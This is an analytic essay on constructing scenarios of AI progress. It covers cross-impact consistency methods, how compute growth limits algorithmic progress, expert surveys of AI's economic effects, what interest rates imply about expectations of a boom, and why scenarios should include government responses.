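The negotiated cap in the worked example is as consistent as the status quo, but this doesn't make the two equally likely. If the chance of an agreement between the United States and China is 5%, the chance of a negotiated cap can't be higher than 5%, because the agreement is part of it. The scores can't be used to estimate the chance of an agreement, because they only describe how strongly conditions support one another once they exist. Nor is a scenario with a total of 3 necessarily three times as likely as one with a total of 1.

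Counting simulated runs doesn't show how likely a scenario is. If 60% of a model's runs end with a cap, that share reflects the experts' scores, the starting point and the size of the random disturbances. Ross says such shares are frequencies within the model, not probabilities of real scenarios. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, and GO-Science treated likelihoods as out of scope.

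An inconsistent combination can also be real. Ross and Ross start their German model in 2025 with their panel's description of the actual situation, and that description is unbalanced by the model's own rules. This is unsurprising, because policies, technologies and habits conflict during an energy transition. They probably would during an AI transition too. If an author rejects every unbalanced combination, the scenarios may leave out the years when governments and companies make their most important decisions.

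Sometimes no combination passes. Ross cites this as one of the criticisms that Salo and colleagues made of such methods in 2022. Suppose, in another invented example, that growing compute leads to binding rules, binding rules lead to a cap, a cap makes people relax and return to voluntary rules, and voluntary rules let compute grow again. None of the four combinations of compute and regulation is consistent, but the story is believable, because governments might well alternate between tightening and loosening their rules for decades.

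### Getting from here to there

A consistent scenario describes a world at one time, but not how that world came about. The steps of the updating procedure look like a history, but the worked example showed that they depend on a rule about who moves first, and that rule doesn't represent how long it takes to negotiate a treaty or build a data centre. Ross describes the steps as structured expert judgment on a "thin cross-impact scaffold" and warns against treating them as validated dynamics. Ross and Ross acknowledge that even a consistent pathway may make a poor story. In the pathway their panel chose, a random transition makes climate policy strict in 2045, and the model gives no political reason for it.

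In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) criticize both morphological analysis and cross-impact balance for returning an end state without a sequence of events. Their program builds the sequences. An analyst lists the possible events, what must be true before each can happen, and what each one changes. In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, an embargo can last only while the oil-producing countries act together, and the program applies this rule at every step. It then finds every outcome the actors can reach within a fixed number of events.

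The first test used relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. The program found eight narratives of up to five events, and across these, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, all between pairs the program had identified. In a second test, on shipping, the program found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The list of possible events was written after all this had happened, so the tests are weaker than real forecasts would be.

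Applying such a program to a cap on compute might show that some worlds that pass a consistency test cannot be reached by 2030.

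## Compute and algorithmic progress: can one change without the other?

An expert filling in a cross-impact table would score the link between compute and algorithms with a few numbers between −3 and +3. Several researchers have instead written the link as an equation and tried to estimate its terms. They disagree about how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed, but their equations show what someone has to believe to keep algorithmic progress on trend in that case.

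### Why time horizons may follow compute

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows 0.454 times as fast as training compute and algorithms together. To work out how fast algorithms improve, they add an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute (the computing power researchers use to test new methods), and k is a constant. A higher λ means extra experiments help more. A higher β means each percentage improvement gets harder to find as A rises.

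Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute stays flat while A keeps rising, this rate falls towards zero. It can hold steady only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run:

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

On this view, algorithms have improved by a steady factor each year because developers have kept adding compute for experiments. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

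growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Suppose that the horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. A working month of 167 hours is 7.4 doublings away, so AI reaches that horizon in 4.3 years. Now suppose that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, which halves its logarithmic growth rate. Each doubling of the horizon then takes 14 months, and AI needs 8.6 years to reach one working month.

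With the factor of 0.454, a seven-month doubling time requires compute and algorithms together to improve about 14-fold a year, with roughly 3.9-fold from compute and 3.5-fold from algorithms. If only the growth of compute is halved, the combined improvement falls to 2.0 × 3.5, or about sevenfold a year, and the horizon doubles every nine and a half months.

| Assumption | Years from one hour to one working month |
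|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both stay on trend | 4.3 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms stay on trend | 5.8 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms depend on compute and researchers, and hiring continues | 7.8 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms depend on compute alone | 8.6 |

The 7.8-year figure uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that the horizon's growth would fall by about 45%, not 50%, if hiring continued. If either of the last two rows is right, an author who keeps algorithmic progress on trend misses more than half of the delay.

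The OpenAI projection is based on estimates of the company's past research compute, drawn from its tax filings and data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It uses the company's spending forecast up to 2030, as reported by the news site *The Information*, with growth assumed to continue at the 2029–30 rate after that. Compute growth slows only from about 2028, so AI reaches the earlier milestones nearly on time and the later ones late. The delay for one-month tasks is longer at 80% reliability (seven years) than at 50% because AI reaches the stricter standard later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

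In the two model families they tested, the horizon rose a little less steeply at the largest scales. When they allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven, and it could be longer still.

### The faster trend since 2024

The derivation assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's later figures fit this assumption poorly. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

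If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four means that compute's doubling time must have fallen by the same ratio. Compute that used to grow fourfold a year would have had to grow about elevenfold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that benefit from scale.

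This test isn't decisive. Whitfill and colleagues count all research compute, and the compute used for experiments may have grown faster than the compute used for the largest training runs. Two years is also a short period. Still, something besides compute has probably contributed. Possibilities include better data, new ways of training models to reason, and AI tools that help researchers.

In the worked example, the delay from slower compute growth depends on what caused the recent acceleration. At a four-month doubling time, AI goes from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks in 2.5 years. Halving the growth of compute would add another 2.5 years if compute drove all of the acceleration. The delay would be shorter if much of the acceleration came from better data, which developers could keep improving with the chips they have.

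### Stopping compute growth in 2027

A more detailed simulation gives a similar result. The AI Futures Project's model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes human researchers and AI labour as well as compute. One of the model's developers simulated a halt in compute growth by entering a modified compute forecast into an unreleased version of the team's website and keeping Kokotajlo's values for the other parameters.

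The main milestone is the automated coder, which AI Futures Project defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Growth of training and experimental compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as forecast | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
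| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Two more years of growth make a large difference because developers keep the chips they already have and lose only those they would have added. They have most of the compute they need for the automated coder by 2029, but not by 2027.

The developer also checked the result with simpler arithmetic. In the model, ten times more experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times more productive. Experimental compute grows two- to threefold a year, which raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4. Growth in human labour adds a factor of about 1.15, so compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Once compute stops growing, software progress falls gradually towards 30% of its normal rate and averages about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Without growth in training compute, overall progress roughly halves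 again, leaving it about four times slower, as in the full simulation.

This was an informal run with one person's parameters, so the exact year deserves little weight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

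The baseline has also moved. Three months after publishing the model, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. A stop at the start of 2027 would then come about 18 months before the milestone instead of three years. That is closer to the 2029 case in the table, so the delay would probably be well under nine years, though estimating it would require rerunning the model.

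### Can AI researchers replace chips?

Human researchers can't easily make up for missing compute, but a very large number of AI researchers might. Tom Davidson argues for this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, all measured relative to today. Davidson weights the two inputs equally (α = 0.5). The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ = −0.2. With today's compute, then, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software improve only about 30 times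 faster than it does now.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times today's labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI had argued that the ceiling might be low. It cited a study of American manufacturing whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that at that value a software-only takeoff would stall before making AI ten times more efficient. Epoch acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

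Davidson gives several reasons why ρ should be closer to zero in AI research than in a factory. Economists estimated ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their data cover additional workers, but not workers who become cleverer or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that replacing every median employee with someone as good as the best would make progress about six times faster. AI companies could also change how they do research, by stopping weak experiments early or working on methods that need few experiments.

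Davidson also finds the ceilings themselves implausible. With a ρ of −0.4, for example, even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress ten times faster. His view is an intuition, though one informed by talking to AI researchers. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Their range is compatible with most of the values in the table.

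*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with the same total compute as a leading developer but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect many fast AI researchers to make much more. The argument shows that labour matters, but not that adding labour speeds up progress as much as removing it slows progress down. With a ρ of −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress four times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes progress only 2.4 times faster.

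Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so a fixed supply of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't provide more of those. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen. Davidson argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed.

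He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. Epoch AI has since been less definite. It thinks some analyses underestimated past software progress, which makes an explosion seem too unlikely, but also ignored improvements that work only at large scale, which has the opposite effect.

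If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow until AI takes over research, and might then become much faster than today. The date of that takeover is therefore crucial to the scenario. Progress would stay exactly on trend only if the additional AI labour happened to offset the missing compute, and an author who assumes this should explain why it would.

### Improvements that depend on scale

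Compute and algorithms are also linked because some methods become more valuable as training runs grow. For *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech trained small models with older and newer methods. They compared LSTMs, a design common in language models until about 2017, with Transformers, which nearly all leading models use today. In training runs of 10^15 calculations, an LSTM needed about six times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same result. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, it needed 26 times as much.

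Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of recent years, they estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts these gains to efficiency doubling times of about 7 months when compute grows and about 13 months when it doesn't.

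If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of new ideas came from two older ones whose benefits grew with model size. These were the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. When compute stops growing, these additional gains stop too, even if researchers can still run all their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of model families probably couldn't have detected this effect, because both families consist of modern Transformers.

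Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but doubts the numbers. The largest experiments used 10^18 calculations, and those on LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so an estimate for runs of 10^23 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out post-training, the additional training that turns a raw model into a useful one, and improvements in training data. At the largest scale, it estimates a 2.23-fold improvement a year, while Epoch's best guess for all software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

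DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a popular example of progress with little compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, its final training run took 2.8 million hours on restricted chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful ones for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at scale. The example therefore shows that a developer with fewer chips can do very well, but not that the same methods would have helped much on the far smaller training runs of a few years earlier.

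The 13-month doubling time is also not a reliable guide to progress after a halt today, because developers would be stuck at the scale of 2027 rather than 2017 and could keep looking for methods that work at that scale. Forethought thinks progress could be either slow or fast. Progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people assumed, which suggests that it would be slow again. But each increase in scale may make new methods available, and AI researchers might find many that nobody has yet had time to look for.

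The dependence also makes it harder to suppose the opposite, that compute keeps growing while algorithms stand still. A good method beats the old one by a wider margin on larger training runs, which makes it easier to notice. Today, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. A plan to expand compute while holding back algorithms, such as AI 2040's, therefore needs a strong reason why nobody would find the better methods.

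### Physical limits and the details of a slowdown

Compute growth may slow without any law or treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once and would rather expand in tenfold steps, checking the returns after each one. Larger projects also take longer to complete. As a hypothetical example, if each tenfold step takes one year, compute grows tenfold a year, but if each takes two years, it grows only about 3.2-fold a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists permit backlogs, queues for grid connections, too few transmission lines and equipment shortages among the obstacles for data centres.

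*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. It also predicts that developers will run out of natural training text at around the same time. A scenario based on this forecast should include the data shortage as well as the compute slowdown, because better data might otherwise have helped keep software improving.

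Forecasters sometimes assume that compute and algorithmic progress will slow together. The timelines forecast published with AI 2027 assumed that growth would continue at half the old rate after 2028, with compute rising 2.35-fold a year and algorithms improving 1.5-fold. *Comments on AI 2027* criticises these numbers as implausible, and one of the forecast's authors replied that they were quick guesses with little effect on the median date. They could matter a great deal to someone using the forecast to study a slowdown.

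An author who stops the growth of compute therefore has to settle at least four things besides the cause:

- **Which compute stops.** A limit on the size of single training runs leaves developers free to buy more chips for experiments. A shortage of chips affects training, experiments and the running of AI researchers.
- **Whether growth stops or the stock shrinks.** Developers who keep their chips can continue experimenting at the old scale. Developers who lose most of them can't.
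- **What else drives algorithms.** This includes hiring, data, the share of research that AI does, and how well AI labour can replace compute. An author who doesn't want to choose a value for ρ can at least state the fastest pace that the scenario allows.
- **How the stop ends.** Developers may resume at the old rate, or they may catch up with where they would have been.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts that the restart would probably fall somewhere between those two outcomes. Improvements that depend on scale are one reason to expect some catching up. A method discovered during the halt might make training three times more efficient on existing chips and, in Forethought's illustration, 100 times more efficient on a much larger run later. In that case, a five-year halt would delay AI by less than five years, and the first large training runs afterwards could bring an unusually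 big jump.

### The chips a fast takeoff needs

If compute limits algorithmic progress, it also limits how fast a takeoff can be. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, fitting five years of normal progress into one year would also require fitting in five years of compute growth. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, it would have to grow by a factor of 4^5, or about 1,000, in that year. Nobody could build that much so quickly, so such a takeoff is impossible under this model.

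Davidson's formula is less restrictive. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, so the ceiling on the pace rises in proportion to compute. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster by September 2027. To reach that speed, OpenBrain would need at least nine times today's compute if ρ is −0.4, and about 1.6 times today's compute if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.1, today's chips could be enough. The first two figures are minimums because they assume unlimited AI labour, and AI researchers also need chips to run on.

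Forethought has published calculations with and without growing compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute for experiments constant, so its results can be used in a scenario where chip supplies have stalled. *Speed-up calculator* assumes that compute for training and running AI keeps growing exponentially after AI has taken over the research, so a scenario that caps compute can't consistently use its speed-ups.

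A takeoff that needs nine times the compute also needs new data centres and the electricity to run them. AI might eventually design better chips or speed up construction, but permits and grid connections would still take time. Most of the building would therefore have to start before the takeoff, so investors would have to commit the money before anyone could be sure that AI would take over the research.

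## Growth, jobs and interest rates: do other forecasts move with the AI?

Investors who pay for data centres before a takeoff have to guess what the whole economy will look like afterwards, and so do scenario writers. They can easily suppose that AI surpasses people at most work, but they then have to choose new values for growth, wages and interest rates, and it is tempting to leave these close to today's.

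In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to supply those values. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study, and one of its economists carried it out with researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most results group the AI company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

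### What the respondents expected

Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, while robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would adopt it.

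In their all-things-considered forecasts, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely more than the 2.4% of 2021–25. The other groups' medians ranged from 2.4% to 3%. Economists expected this small change even though, on average, they gave the slow AI scenario a probability of only 39%, compared with 47% for the moderate one and 14% for the rapid one.

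The next table gives the median forecasts for the rapid scenario. The ranges in brackets run from the median respondent's 10th percentile estimate to the 90th.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 55% (46–61) | 80% (70–85) |
| AI experts | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 54% (46–61) | 80% (70–90) |
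| Superforecasters | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 55% (47–63) | 75% (65–85) |
| General public | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 58% (53–63) | 80% (73–85) |
| Latest figure in the survey | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |

These changes are large, but all of them have precedents in the United States. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, labour-force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s. No group's median forecast is close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI discuss.

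The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario and found about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050. The pooled 90th percentile for growth was 8.4%.

Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be about 59% if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. The study attributes the gap, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, but adds that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too. The gap between these conditional forecasts therefore isn't a clean estimate of the effect of faster AI alone.

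### Real bottlenecks or too fixed an economy?

In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited bottlenecks. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because firms had to reorganise before they could benefit. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an ageing population and regulation, and one wrote that power plants and robots have to be built first.

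Slow adoption is a convincing explanation for modest growth forecasts for 2030, since even in the rapid scenario, economists expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours by then. It is less convincing for the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt systems that already surpassed people in 2030, and AI would presumably have kept improving. A delay in adoption should push much of the growth into this later period, but the median economist's growth forecast rises only from 3.3% in the late 2020s to 3.5%.

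A better explanation for low growth in the 2040s is that some necessary work stays with people. In a simplified example, every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, and AI takes over half of the work at almost no cost. The people who did that half move to the other half, so output can double but can't grow further. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If AI takes over 80% of the work, output can rise fivefold, which adds about 8 points a year over the same period.

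Economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s differ by 1.5 percentage points between the rapid and slow scenarios. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to AI taking over about a quarter of the work in 20 years, or nearer a third after allowing for people who leave the labour force. This seems low for a technology that can do most tasks better than people, but it could be right if laws reserve many jobs for humans or customers insist on human workers. The economists do expect care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57%.

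The economists' forecasts also fit together reasonably well. In the rapid scenario, the 2050 economy is 25% larger than in their all-things-considered forecast, labour's share of income is 45% instead of 50%, and fewer people work. Earnings per worker would then be roughly 19% higher. Employers would pay that much only if they still needed workers, so the economists seem to have imagined very capable AI in an economy that still depends on human labour.

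Formal models give different estimates of how much AI would raise growth because they make different assumptions about AI. The lowest estimate in the review by Karger and colleagues is Acemoglu's, at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. He assumed what he considered realistic near-term adoption, and judged that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value or couldn't yet be automated reliably. Aghion and Bunel started from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with added software and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. They expected the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

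At the other extreme, Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research. More output then pays for more machines and better ideas, which raise output again, so growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour, and they too list regulation and physical limits among the obstacles. An author who quotes Acemoglu's figure in a scenario of rapid AI is using an estimate made for much weaker systems.

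Some evidence also suggests that respondents adjusted their economic forecasts too little across the AI scenarios. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and its authors acknowledge that respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to that data. In February 2026, another FRI panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were similar.

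The study finds that economists disagree far more about the economic effects of a given level of AI than about how capable AI will be. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects accounts for 16% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty. This result follows partly from the modest forecasts. If rapid AI adds only about a percentage point to growth, two economists can disagree completely about its probability and still give similar growth figures. The result therefore doesn't show that the pace of AI progress matters little.

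On balance, the forecasts for 2030 look reasonable and those for 2050 look low, unless a large part of the economy stays closed to AI. If an author accepts 3.5% growth, the scenario describes highly capable AI that has not yet been transformative, because growth below the postwar average hardly amounts to a second industrial revolution.

An author therefore has to include adoption among the stated background conditions. Some obstacles to adoption would also weaken as AI improved. Firms took decades to redesign factories around electric motors partly because people had to work out the new designs, and very capable AI could do much of that work. But it couldn't repeal a licensing law, and new power plants would still take time to build.

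### How the wording of a survey sets the background

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios closely resemble those in an earlier survey by FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts repeatedly over three years. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes very capable AI. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and compose a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for a world where AI hardly improves.

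A co-author of the report replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that other questions allowed for much less progress. Some people had told FRI that the slow scenario had already happened. A grant adviser who had recommended funding for FRI added that panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, so few seemed to find it too ambitious. Yarrow answered that nobody can tell how the wording affected the answers without testing a second version. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation differed by 69 years depending on whether the question mentioned "tasks" or "occupations".

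Later evidence on software supports FRI. METR estimates that the best model's 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours, which suggests that AI had more or less reached the slow scenario's coding ability by 2026, though test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. The objection that the survey has no scenario in which AI stalls still stands, because without one the survey can't show how much of the expected growth depends on AI improving at all.

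The wording of the scenarios also affects the conditional forecasts. A forecaster who thinks AI can already do everything in the slow scenario will take it to mean that progress stops, while one who thinks it describes something close to human-level AI will take it to mean a great deal of progress. The two may give the same growth figure while assuming quite different changes in AI.

A second complaint was that FRI reported predicted shares of the panel as probabilities. LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but FRI reported, for example, a 23% chance of rapid progress. These quantities differ, since someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

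The report's author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that FRI could score forecasts against a panel's later judgment, but agreed to add the words "best matching". By 2 December 2025, FRI had gone further and corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The old figures are therefore unsuitable for weighting scenarios by probability.

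### What interest rates should do

Finance offers a check that doesn't depend on how a survey words its questions. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save for it, so they want to lend less and borrow more. The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, then has to rise until lending matches borrowing. Roughly:

real interest rate = ρ + σ × g

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and σ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When σ is 1, somebody who becomes 1% richer values an extra dollar about 1% less. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. The economists' 3.5% growth would imply 4.5% if consumption per person grew as fast as the economy.

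Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (also a co-author of the 2026 survey) and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to ask whether markets expected transformative AI. They argued that long-term rates should rise if people expect AI to make everyone rich, because they have less need to save, and also if they expect it to kill everyone, because savings would be worthless. Real rates on 30-year American government bonds were below 2% at the time, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within 30 years. They preferred interest rates to share prices as a measure because fast growth raises companies' future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today.

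In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect a boom, yields should have risen. In a simple version of the theory, the fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But there were only a few such releases, and other news also moves bond prices.

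Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident a boom is coming, but weak evidence that they have ruled one out. Suppose investors give a 10% chance to 30 years of growth at 30% and a 90% chance to growth at 2%. After a 30-year boom, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them, so the price of a 30-year bond depends almost entirely on the ordinary case. Compared with certain 2% growth, the chance of a boom lowers the bond's price by about a tenth and raises its yearly yield only from 3% to about 3.35%. At even odds, the yield would be 5.3%. Investors may also be wrong, so low rates don't show that a boom won't happen.

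Another reply is that the gains may go to few people. The formula uses the consumption growth that savers expect for themselves. Someone who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down, even if the owners of AI companies expect to become very rich. Uncertainty about who will gain has a similar effect. An author can therefore combine fast growth with fairly low interest rates, but only by assuming that most savers get little of the growth or don't expect to benefit from it.

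### What cannot stay at today's values

Interest rates may have to change before the AI arrives. If lenders expect 30% growth to start in two years, a ten-year loan covers two ordinary years and eight boom years, so its average rate under the formula is about 25%. Karnofsky's nearcast, in which the economy looks ordinary a year before transformative AI, therefore works only if most lenders, unlike Magma's leaders, don't expect the AI, or if they don't expect to share in the boom.

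Higher rates would in turn make compute more expensive to finance. At a real rate of 3%, a data centre that takes five years to pay off has to return $1.16 for each dollar invested, but at 31% it has to return about $3.86. An author who keeps today's interest rates while growth soars therefore greatly understates the cost of financing data centres. Soaring revenue might cover the difference, but the author would have to show that it does.

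Once people use AI for a large share of the work, output growth can't stay near 2% unless the remaining human work limits it. Labour's share of income probably can't stay at its present 55%, because more income would go to the owners of chips, robots and AI companies. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labour's share to fall to 45%, and the AI experts expected it to fall to 40%. A lower labour share would probably also concentrate wealth, unless ownership spreads or governments redistribute the gains.

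Jobs are harder to predict. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, against 5% otherwise, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. A scenario can therefore keep the unemployment rate near its present level while millions of people lose their jobs, so its author should also report labor force participation and wages. Wages rise if human work remains the bottleneck, but may collapse if AI can replace nearly all of it. Korinek's model of such an economy predicts a collapse unless governments redistribute income.

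## When a scenario must include new laws and government action

If wages collapsed, voters and governments would probably try to do something about it. Yet in many scenarios, a danger grows while everyone outside the AI companies stays passive. Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome, and so predict that society will sleepwalk into it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and predictions about the Y2K computer bug.

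Schubert suggests two causes of this sleepwalk bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction should account for everyone's likely actions. Speakers have a reason to blur the two, because listeners know that somebody will act and may ignore a warning. A confident prediction of disaster alarms them more, and may prove false if they respond by preventing the disaster.

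*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* builds on Schubert's post and recommends making conditional predictions instead. A scenario writer can likewise warn about what would happen if no government responds, as long as the writer states that assumption and doesn't present the result as a forecast.

Readers of Schubert's post replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and the crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Another reader pointed out that nobody had collected a representative sample of warnings to see how they turned out. Some of the predicted disasters that didn't occur might also not have happened even if nobody had acted, in which case their absence isn't evidence that people prevented them.

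Schubert agreed that sleepwalking happens and claimed only that people expect it too often. He added a list of conditions that make it more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to react.
- It is uncertain or hard to observe. He mentions AGI as a possible case.
- People can see it but care more about other things.
- The actors are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost.
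- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Several of these conditions could hold for AI, so an author can't assume that governments will cope just because people usually overestimate how often governments sleepwalk into disaster. If governments in a scenario do nothing, the author should use at least one of these conditions to explain why.

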